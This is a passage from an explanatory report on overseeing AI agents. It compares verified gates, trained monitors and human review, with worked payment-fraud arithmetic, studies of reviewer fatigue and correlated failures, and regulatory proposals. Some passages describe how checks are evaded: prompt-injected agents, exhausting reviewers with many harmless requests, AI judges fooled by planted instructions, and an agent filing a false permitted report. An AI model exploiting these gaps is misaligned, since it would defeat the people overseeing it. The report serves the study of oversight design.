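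The rows can't be used to rank the monitors because the tasks differ so much. The two rows for the action classifier are more informative, since they show that the same monitor's miss rate was three times as high on real cases as on invented ones. The real cases may be harder, but there were only 52 of them, and the monitor missed nine, which is consistent with a true miss rate between about 9% and 30%.

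A developer can usually lower one error rate by letting the other rise. If the firm sets its payment alarm to go off at a score of 0.5 instead of 0.8, the monitor will miss less fraud but stop more honest payments. When harm is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Somebody then has to sort through about 4,080 alarms to find the 83 genuine ones.

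Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but developers report that this reasoning is not always a complete or faithful guide to the model's behaviour.

### What testing can establish

A monitor that catches all 3,000 harmful cases in a test could still have a true miss rate above zero. If it misses each case independently with probability p, it catches all n cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is just under 5% for p = 0.001 and n = 3,000. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the monitor misses one case, the tester would need about 4,700 cases in total to make the same claim.

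The test cases must be independent. If a tester makes 3,000 attacks by rewording 30 ideas a hundred times each, a monitor that detects one version of an idea may catch them all. The test is then closer to one with 30 cases, which supports only the claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

The result also applies only to inputs like those in the test. Attackers look for inputs that the monitor handles badly, so their attempts won't be a random sample of the test inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues add that inputs change over time even without an attacker, and that widespread use of powerful AI will create situations nobody has tested.

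Most tests cannot confirm a very low failure rate, even if conditions never change. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most 1 in a billion. At that limit, the software fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running, the wait would still be about 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the rate well.

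Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to repair 23 faults to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 1.3 years. AI monitors partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies on stored cases. The supply of cases then becomes the limit. Anthropic's test had 52 real harmful examples, while supporting a miss rate below 1 in a billion would take about 3 billion independent ones, correctly labelled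 and similar to what the monitor will meet.

A proof avoids this arithmetic for the part of the system it covers. But testing remains the main evidence for the assumptions behind the proof, so the same limits apply to a claim that the world model is wrong at most once in a billion steps.

### Harm for which nobody wrote a rule

A trained monitor doesn't need a formal definition of the harm it looks for. It can flag a threat in the agent's letter to the plumber, even though nobody has written a formal rule that separates threats from hard bargaining. It can also detect unusual patterns in permitted actions. The gate approves the seven payments of £9,000 to strangers and the £50,000 payment to the supplier whose bank details a fraudster has changed. A monitor trained on the firm's past payments could flag both, since the firm has never paid anyone that way before.

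The same monitor might flag a legitimate payment to an emergency plumber, because that is unusual too. When it raises an alarm, someone still has to investigate whether the payment is legitimate.

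## What does human review guarantee?

Nobody can prove how many harmful outputs a human reviewer will catch. Researchers can only measure what people catch under particular conditions, and the results range from nearly everything to almost nothing.

### Approval, inspection and audit

An employee who has to approve each payment before the money leaves can stop a £2,000 payment on a forged invoice if she notices the forgery. Only review before payment can prevent the harm, but every payment has to wait for her.

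Inspecting only a sample of payments takes less time but leaves most of them unread. Suppose the agent makes 500 payments a day, and an auditor checks a random 25 after the money has gone. Each payment has a 5% chance of being in the sample. If a fraudster submits one forged invoice a day, the chance that at least one reaches the auditor within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. If she overlooks 30% of the forgeries she reads, her chance of discovering the fraud falls to about 66%. At £2,000 an invoice, the firm has lost £60,000 after those 30 days. Sampling can reveal repeated faults and show roughly how common they are, but the firm can't rely on it to stop any particular one.

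A full audit at the end of the month also comes too late to stop the seven £9,000 payments to strangers, but it can reveal the pattern. Each payment may look reasonable to whoever approves it, and the pattern appears only when someone reads them together, as the auditor does. The firm can then try to recover the money and change the rule. Audits therefore suit reversible harm, such as a transfer that the bank may return, and not harm that nobody can undo, such as the agent emailing a customer list to a criminal.

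### Faults that seldom occur

Most of what an AI agent produces is harmless, so its reviewers are looking for something rare, which people do badly. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a target object in pictures. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

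Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's breast screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer. The hospital's experts missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday work than the six radiologists missed in the session.

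The effect can be even larger for very rare targets. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players were not trained screeners, and some of the rare items may have been harder to recognise.

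Obvious remedies for missing rare targets don't help much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of common targets and telling people how they had done increased the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues suggest why slower answers may not help in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026). A person whose attention has drifted can look at a picture for longer and still not see what is in it.

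Reading invoices differs from searching pictures, so these percentages don't carry over to the payment agent. But employees probably also miss a larger share of forged invoices when forgeries are rare. If so, a firm that tests its employees on a pile of invoices, half of them forged, will overestimate the share of forgeries they catch in an ordinary week.

### Work that looks finished

**Automation bias** is the tendency to trust an automated system too much and stop forming an independent view of the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it among the ways oversight of fast AI agents weakens, along with fatigue from repeated decisions and the gradual loss of the skills a reviewer needs.

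Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues measured how well people check an AI agent's work in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). Each of 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Although the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, they found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

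A manager therefore can't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which approvals to check again. The time spent was more informative, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that slower review would have caught more defects, because the extra time may have gone into repairing the ones they found.

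Seeing the agent fail seems to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task just before had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

Reviewers can also overrule an AI that is right. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 1,760 readings of mammograms in which a radiologist acted as second reader after an AI system. The radiologists missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly marked and they dismissed. The AI had also missed the other 32, so the radiologists may have been influenced by the lack of a mark, or the cancers may simply have been hard to see.

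### More output than people can read

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, counting their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague can review before they become part of it. By the end, the monthly number of pull requests was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each faced about twice as many changes.

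| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but roughly doubled the number she approved without comment. An approval without comment may still follow a careful reading, but almost all of the additional reviews left no evidence of one.

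The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such figures miss security faults, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The result could also mean that the lost comments had not been preventing many reversals. The study covers one company with a generous AI budget, so it can't settle which explanation is right.

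Approval prompts put even more decisions in front of people. A programming agent may stop dozens of times in a session to ask whether it can run a command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its agent approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A trained classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

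Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own at risk. A developer protecting her own customer database may read the prompts more carefully. But real users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission prompts switched off. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls the underlying problem approval fatigue.

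*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person more often can make a system less safe. Suppose 10 of a day's 500 payments are harmful. One monitor sends an employee the 20 most suspicious, which include 8 of the harmful ones. She reads them carefully and catches 90% of those 8, or about 7. If another monitor sends her all 500, she soon stops reading closely and catches only 5 of the 10 harmful ones. The best number to send depends on how quickly her attention fades and how well the monitor ranks the payments, and the firm would have to measure both.

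### Why nobody can state a general error bound

A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, regardless of who wrote it or how many proofs it has already checked. A human reviewer's chance of missing a fault depends on the fault, the reviewer and the working conditions. A general bound on that chance would have to hold for the worst combination of these, in which the reviewer may miss nearly every fault.

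How well human review works depends on the task and the reviewer's expertise as well as on workload. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 75% of the hidden defects in one task and 8% in another. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so using agents regularly may not make someone better at checking the agents' work.

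Incentives also affect how well people review. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, although rarity still influenced their search more. Paying reviewers for each invoice they clear gives them a reason to read each one less carefully.

The way an agent's work is displayed also affects human review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology firm judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. Half of the answers were wrong. Sometimes participants saw only the agent's ordinary log, a long list of steps and screenshots. At other times they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Accuracy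 was 73% with the log alone and 77% with the added list, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was higher with the list, at 4.8 rather than 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 7. The list showed a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had assessed as met, including some that it hadn't met, and the researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the false confidence.

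An attacker who controls part of an agent's input might also make the agent send hundreds of harmless requests before the harmful one, so that the human reviewer is tired by the time it arrives. This doesn't work against a proof checker, because its accuracy doesn't drop with the number of requests.

A firm can still measure its own reviewers. It could copy Evans and colleagues and slip forged invoices into the ordinary queue, rarely enough that nobody expects them. If the reviewers missed 12 out of 60, the firm could say with 95% confidence that they miss between about 11% and 32% of such forgeries. That estimate would apply only to those reviewers, that workload and those kinds of forgery, so the firm would need a new one when any of them changed.

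### What people can do that a fixed rule cannot

Human reviewers can object to something that nobody specified in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures beforehand. An employee can hold back an agent's letter to a plumber because she finds it cruel, even if no rule mentions cruelty, though she may not do so reliably.

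Reviewers may also learn what they want only when they see the result. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people change what they counted as a correct answer while an agent worked. One person noticed an error in a list of recipes but decided the list was good enough. For such tasks, no specification written at the start would have matched the user's final judgement. The researchers expect review to remain necessary even as models improve.

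People seem to engage more with questions about aims than with requests for permission. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, and the figure doesn't show how many bad plans users accepted. Still, the difference suggests that a firm makes better use of an employee's attention by asking her which bills the agent should pay this week than by asking her to confirm each transfer.

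That choice often involves competing interests. If the account holds £5,000 and the firm owes £4,000 each to a plumber and a cleaner, somebody has to decide whose need is more urgent or whether to split the money. A rule could rank creditors by date, but whoever wrote it would have decided without knowing that the cleaner's rent is due. An employee can listen to both and, if the same conflict keeps arising, persuade the firm to change the rule.

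The reviewer can also answer for the decision. The plumber can ask her why he wasn't paid, and her manager can overrule or discipline her. In the 2026 thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann asks which institutions could keep verified AI systems accountable and open to challenge, and worries that society could adopt the technology and lose the channels through which people now influence its institutions. A proof can show the plumber that the agent followed the rule, but it doesn't give him a way to challenge the rule itself.

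Making someone responsible for a review doesn't make them able to do it. An employee who signs for 500 payments a day can't have checked them all, because reading them properly would take longer than a day. Blaming her when one is forged does little to prevent the next forgery. If the firm wants to hold her responsible, it has to give her few enough payments to check, the information to judge them and the authority to refuse them.

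### Help from another AI

An AI assistant can read everything and point the reviewer to likely faults, and some of the evidence for this is encouraging. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists who assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals judged 81.8% of the points raised only by AI reviewers to be correct. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that in trials of a Google tool for conference authors, 35.4% of those with theory papers found gaps that took over an hour to fix. The judges who graded AI-written proofs for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) said that AI summaries of possible problems made them faster and more accurate. Their agreement with the model that wrote the summaries did not change significantly, which suggests that they weren't simply copying its verdicts.

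These results mostly show that the assistants' comments are useful. The evidence that they help people catch more of the serious faults is weaker. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems in code, but no more of the severe ones, and saved them no time. The reviews drew the experts' attention to the places the AI commented on. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a large AI conference that added AI reviews to its human ones. Of those surveyed, 49.4% said the AI review overlooked points a person would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it changed their view of a paper.

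The main objection is that the reviewer now depends on a second system that nobody has verified. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small test in which AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of planted bugs, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. When one program calculated a rate by the wrong method, the AI reviewer declared it correct in all five runs, each time raising a different issue about whether the data were sorted. An assistant may also find a fault but misjudge it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares AI and human graders of university-level proofs, found that AI judges sometimes identified a fatal error and still gave the proof generous marks.

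The objection is much stronger when an assistant reports nothing than when it warns of a problem. If the assistant reports that the account number on an invoice differs from last month's, the employee can compare the two in seconds. Similarly, in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two expert mathematicians checked 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. They confirmed 26. In the other three, the judge had wrongly reported a missing case.

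The proofs that the AI judge had not faulted were harder to check. The judge had classed 371 as taking a different route from the human proof, and the experts read a random sample of 18. Even if all 18 had been sound, up to about 15% of the 371 could still have contained errors, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit, the experts would have had to read many more proofs, which the judge was supposed to save them from doing.

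If AI assistants tend to notice the same things, adding more of them helps less than adding more people would. In the study of *Nature*-family reviews, the criticisms made by two AI reviewers overlapped by 20.9%, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. The firm can reduce this problem by using a different developer's model to check the payment agent, though models trained on similar data may still miss the same errors. It can also ask the employee to record her own judgement before she sees the assistant's. She then can't simply adopt its verdict, but she has to read every invoice herself, so the firm saves little of her time.

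## What gets through each check, alone and combined?

The three checks tend to fail on different outputs, which is the main reason to combine them.

| | Verified gate | Trained monitor | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard applied | A written formal rule | Patterns learned from examples, or a model's reading of instructions | A person's judgement |
| Form of guarantee | A proof that no approved output breaks the rule, if the world model and the trusted base are right | Error rates measured on test cases | Error rates measured for particular reviewers, tasks and workloads |
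| Outputs covered | Those for which someone can write a formal rule | Anything the model can take as input | Anything a person has the time and skill to judge |
| Typical failure | Harm that the rule permits, and harmless outputs that lack a proof | Attacks unlike the test cases, and many false alarms | Rare faults, fatigue, and trust in work that looks finished |
| Speed | Under a millisecond for simple rules, longer for long proofs | Often seconds | Minutes or more |
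| Main costs | Writing rules, finding proofs and handling blocked outputs | Computing time and sorting through alarms | Salaries and delays |

Zhang and colleagues timed their gate, which requires certificates for the facts behind an action. It took 0.4 milliseconds to decide, or about 200 milliseconds including the time to produce the certificates. An AI judge, a model that reads a proposed action and gives a verdict, took about 4.5 seconds.

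### One million actions

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions. Of these, 100 are harmful, and 60 of the harmful ones break the written rule. These numbers are made up to show the arithmetic.

The gate stops the 60 actions that break the rule. It also blocks 2% of the 999,900 harmless actions, or 19,998, because it receives no proof for them. A trained monitor detects 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless ones. Employees review every alert and wrongly clear 30% of the harmful actions the monitor flagged.

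| | Gate alone | Monitor and reviewers | Gate, then monitor and reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the gate stops | 60 | – | 60 |
| Harmful actions the monitor flags | – | 90 of 100 | 36 of 40 |
| All alerts | – | About 5,090 | About 4,936 |
| Harmful actions the reviewers stop | – | 63 | About 25 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 40 | 37 | About 15 |
| Harmless actions the gate blocks | 19,998 | – | 19,998 |

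The monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions that reach it, and the reviewers wrongly clear another 27%, so 37% get through. If the rule covers c of the 100 harmful actions, about 0.37 × (100 − c) get through all three checks, which is 33 if c is 10 and 4 if c is 90. A better method of finding proofs would block fewer than the current 19,998 harmless actions, but the same 15 harmful ones would get through because none of them breaks the rule.

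The figure of 15 assumes that the monitor detects both kinds of harm equally well. Actions that break a written rule may be easier to recognise. If the monitor detects all 60 of those and only 30 of the other 40, its overall rate is still 90%. But after the gate, it catches 30 instead of 36, and 19 harmful actions get through.

The gate also makes the reviewers' job harder, because it removes more than half of the harmful actions but only 2% of the harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real falls from about 1 in 57 to 1 in 137. Since people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, the reviewers may wrongly clear more than 30% of the harmful actions they review. If they clear 50%, 22 harmful actions get through.

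### Overriding the gate

At four minutes each, people would need 1,337 hours to handle the 20,058 actions that the gate blocks, compared with 329 hours for the monitor's 4,936 alerts. The agents can save much of this time by correcting a proof or proposing a different action. When they can't, a busy company will be tempted to let employees override the gate.

When an employee overrides a block, the guarantee no longer covers that action. Only 1 in 334 blocked actions is harmful, so employees are again looking for something rare. Suppose they wrongly approve 30% of the 60 harmful ones, and approved actions go ahead immediately. Another 18 harmful actions then get through, for a total of 33, only slightly fewer than the 37 without a gate. If employees approve more than 37% of the 60, more harmful actions get through than with no gate.

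The company can limit this problem by handling two kinds of block differently. If the gate has calculated that a payment would take the day's total to £10,700, the payment definitely breaks the rule. A manager who thinks the rule is wrong should test a change on other cases and then change the rule, instead of waiving it for one payment. If the gate just can't prove that a payment follows the rule, an employee can supply a missing fact, for instance by confirming a fee with the bank, and the gate can check the payment again. The guarantee then also depends on that fact being correct.

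Zhang and colleagues' gate similarly refers an action to a person when the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks the action when the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that an AI reviewer's approval should never override a mechanical rejection. An attacker who persuades the model can then cause an unnecessary block, but can't remove a necessary one.

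### When checks fail together

Safety engineers call the use of several protections defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual arithmetic for it. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of 1 in 10 billion if harm requires all ten to fail and their failures are independent, compared with 1% for a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

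For two checks, A and B, the exact formula is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

Multiplying the overall miss rates of checks A and B gives their correct combined miss rate only if B misses the cases A missed as often as it misses other cases.

Suppose a firm has two monitors that each miss 10% of forged invoices. If their failures were independent, 1% of forgeries would get past both. But suppose both monitors read only the invoice, and 8% of forgeries are perfect copies of a real supplier's invoice except for the account number. Both monitors miss these because nothing on the invoice shows that it is forged, so at least 8% of forgeries get through. More monitors reading the same invoice would miss them too, but phoning the supplier would catch them. In tests of payment approval, Zanolini (*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, 2026) found that monitors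 reading the same document failed together and that adding a rule engine helped.

A gate and a human reviewer can also fail for the same reason. If a clerk has entered a fraudster's bank details in the supplier list, the gate and an employee who checks the payment against that list will both find the account there.

Checks can also fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It also cites a study in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

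### Measurements of rules and AI judges together

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often different checks miss the same actions. The test set contained 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. A set of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% of the 560, and one AI judge missed 10.5%. Seven actions (1.3%) got past both, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. With two AI judges that each missed 10.5%, 29 actions (5.2%) got past both, compared with an expected 1.1%.

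Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks:

n = ln P / ln g

We can calculate n as ln P / ln g, where P is the share of cases that all the checks miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the pair was equivalent to little more than one judge. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference.

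Rules help only with the subjects they cover. They missed 46 (52.9%) of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services, databases and similar systems, which they weren't designed for. Better rules don't always improve the combination of rules and judges. Adding a set of cloud rules cut the rules' own miss rate by a fifth, but it stopped none of the harmful actions that any panel of three judges had let through.

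Yang's tests detected no link between the failures of rules and judges, but that does not establish that they fail independently. The rules matched patterns in text and came with no proofs. Their developers had tuned them on some of the test cases, and no attacker adapted to them. On another team's collection of risky commands, every check missed most cases, and failures in the pairs of rules and judges were about midway between complete dependence and independence.

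The tests also had no human reviewers, so some of the miss rates depend on what reviewers would have decided. One judge referred 47 of the 560 cases to human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if reviewers stop all 47 actions and 9.8% if they stop none. If reviewers wrongly clear 30%, as in the example of the million actions, it would be about 3.9%.

AI judges did far worse in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where documents and web pages contained planted instructions or false facts. A judge using GPT-5.4 allowed 99% of the unsafe actions. The best of four improved versions allowed 79%, and it let only 71% of harmless tasks succeed. The certificate gate allowed no unsafe actions in a related test, but the researchers had given it correct certificates.

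### Adding monitors and people to a gate

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested combinations of checks on agents running on two small open models. The attacker hid instructions in the data the agents read. The strictest gate gave an agent only the permissions its current task needed. With this gate, the two models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of attacks, but the gate let through only 1.3% and 7.7%. All the successful attacks came from one task, in which the agent wrote a false report about a pressure reading. The agent had permission to write the report, and no rule required it to be true.

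The researchers then marked untrusted text for the model and added an AI detector. All 156 attacks on each model failed, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. The larger model still completed all its harmless tasks, but the smaller one completed only 44%, compared with 71% with the gate alone. The attacks were not adapted to the defences, so these results don't show what a persistent attacker could achieve.

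Aljumaily and colleagues only simulated human approval, assuming a reviewer who misses more as requests accumulate. Asking the reviewer to approve the most dangerous kinds of action made no difference behind the strictest gate, because the gate had already blocked every such attack. But asking about permitted actions by agents that had read untrusted data reduced the success rate of a fully compromised agent from 23.1% to 8.7%.

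In the same simulation, human review without a gate failed completely, because a compromised agent can keep making requests. Even a reviewer who never tires and catches 90% of harmful requests has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of approving at least one of 20. The researchers therefore propose limiting requests. When the system automatically refused everything after the first request in a session, the share of attacks that achieved something severe fell from 100% to 17%. These percentages depend on the assumed reviewer, but repeated requests help an attacker whenever the reviewer sometimes makes mistakes.

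*The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (2026) gives a less favourable result for fixed rules. It describes 40 runs of an AI agent that attacks computer systems to test their security. The experiment separated the effects of a second AI model, which checked the agent's findings, and fixed rules for accepting them. The measured improvement came from the second model. The rules enforced and recorded decisions but did not account for the filtering. The experiment used only two laboratory targets, so it doesn't show how common this is. The result fits the million-action calculation, in which a rule that covers few of an agent's errors can prevent few of them.

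### Who should do what

In the design Dalrymple and colleagues propose, people settle the specification, ideally through collective deliberation about acceptable risks, and the verifier must approve every output. While the system runs, monitors check for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a trusted backup takes over if they find any.

For the payment agent, managers would choose the £10,000 limit, approve the list of payees and confirm that the bank charges at most £15 per transfer. The gate would apply the limit to every order. A monitor would suspend the agent's payments if the bank charged more than £15 for a transfer.

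In the 2026 version of ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann wants to develop software that shows people counterexamples and hidden assumptions and directs their attention to the decisions that need it. This is meant to let a small team steer and audit a much larger number of agents. Ammann also envisages certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together, since separate proofs about each might not cover the moment when one takes over from another.

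A monitor that only tests the world model would miss the £2,000 payment on the forged invoice, because the money leaves the account exactly as the model predicts. The firm also needs a trained monitor or an employee to examine the invoice itself. Aljumaily and colleagues want people to judge what the gate cannot, such as whether a permitted report is true. Zhang and colleagues would keep human confirmation for financial transfers, deletions and messages to outsiders even with a gate in place. The firm might avoid tiring its reviewers by asking them only about large payments and payees whose details have recently changed.

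Aljumaily and colleagues also advise against relaxing one check because another seems to make it unnecessary. They simulated a weaker gate combined with software that tracks untrusted data and alerts a reviewer when an agent has read some. To save the reviewer time, they then required approval for certain dangerous actions only when the software raised an alert. When the tracking failed completely, 7.7% of attacks had severe results, compared with 1.7% under the original approval rules.

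## Do laws, standards and public programmes call for a verified gate?

None of the main AI laws and agreements requires an AI's outputs to pass a verified gate. Some researchers want formal guarantees to be a condition of deployment, and a British public agency has funded the main attempt to build a gatekeeper. Standards for aircraft software and secure computers do accept formal proofs, but as evidence about a component before it goes into use.

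### Proposals to require guarantees

Makers of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must show that their products are safe before anyone may use them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect failures of some AI systems to become at least as dangerous, and want the same rule to apply to those systems. Above a certain level of risk or capability, the developer would have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, and a regulator could refuse the system without first finding a fault in it.

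They describe levels of risk using the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023. Level 3 covers systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act on their own to a limited degree. From that level upwards, they expect that tests will be too weak and that guarantees relative to a world model will be necessary. Society would set the acceptable risk as a curve, with a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. For example, it might tolerate an accident that kills ten people once in 100 years, but one that kills 1,000 only once in 100,000 years.

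Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridge building as a historical precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to a deeper theory of engineering. Better materials and regular inspections presumably helped too.

Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, should be illegal without quantitative safety bounds. He compares this to the American ban on selling drugs whose rate of bad side effects has not been measured. He reasons that people may one day face an adversary more intelligent than they are, and safeguards that usually work would not be enough against it.

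The comparison with drugs supports a weaker rule than this reason does. Drug makers measure side effects in trials, which are useful because no adversary is causing side effects by searching for cases the trial missed. An intelligent adversary could search for such cases in an AI system, so a developer who met the drug standard would still lack the protection Tegmark has in mind.

Dalrymple and colleagues also have political reasons for their proposal. A formal guarantee requires the developer to write down every assumption, so regulators or the public can challenge any they reject. If the payment gate's proof assumes that the bank never charges more than £15, an inspector can ask for the bank's table of fees. She can't check a trained monitor's weights in the same way.

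Certificates could also help parties that distrust each other. Suppose two rival states agree that the AI systems running their power grids must never send commands to the other's network. Each could give the other a certificate for its system and check the one it receives with its own proof checker. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that several nuclear treaties became possible largely because each side could verify what the other was doing.

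However, a certificate covers less than a treaty inspection. Ammann warns in a 2026 thesis that an outsider needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system actually in use. Even with such assurance, the certificate doesn't show that the rival state has no ungated AI elsewhere. Such AI is harder to find than the missile silos that arms inspectors count, because a copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks.

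A developer who has to pay for a full set of tests with every new model has an incentive to test less thoroughly. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that once people have written a good specification and built the tools to check systems against it, verifying the next system will cost much less. This works best for rules that stay the same across systems, such as a list of forbidden DNA sequences.

### The objection that nobody can write the rule

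A law requiring proof of safety would ban any system for which nobody can define safety. It would ban every chatbot, for example, because nobody has a usable formal rule against harmful advice. If the law instead let developers choose their own specification, a company could claim to comply by proving something irrelevant to safety, such as that no answer exceeds 10,000 words. The regulator therefore has to name the property that developers must prove, and can do so only where experts know how to state it.

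Supporters of a ban on AGI may welcome a requirement that nobody can yet meet. If a system could cause a catastrophe and nobody can define safety for it, they would rather nobody built it. That position is coherent for extremely dangerous systems, but it is a poor basis for regulating ordinary chatbots, whose mistakes people can often notice and correct. A national ban would also leave developers abroad free to continue.

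The objection is weak against narrow requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues mention several that may be feasible even if their more ambitious plans fail, including software that keeps a machine within a geographical boundary, remote shutdown switches, and verified sensors. A regulator could require a proof for any of these without defining harm in general.

### ARIA's plan for a gatekeeper

The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million over four years for Safeguarded AI, the programme that gave the gatekeeper its name. At the launch, Dalrymple said in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) that he hoped to give AI the kind of assurance people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. One suggested use was balancing supply and demand on Britain's electricity grid, a task that cost £7 billion in 2022/3.

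In the first thesis, Dalrymple proposed building the gatekeeper largely out of AI. One set of models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and another would search for proofs. A training process would produce a controller that was easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would then examine the proofs.

He divided the work into three areas, each of which was to refute a claim that sceptics made.

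| Area | Sceptics' claim | Planned demonstration | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software that lets experts who are not mathematicians write models and rules, for instance for power grids | Expanded |
| Machine learning | Provably safe AI could not compete economically | A trained controller with proven bounds that outperforms uncertified ones in simulation | Cancelled |
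| Applications | Nobody would use it | An organisation that relies on such a system in production | Redirected to cybersecurity |

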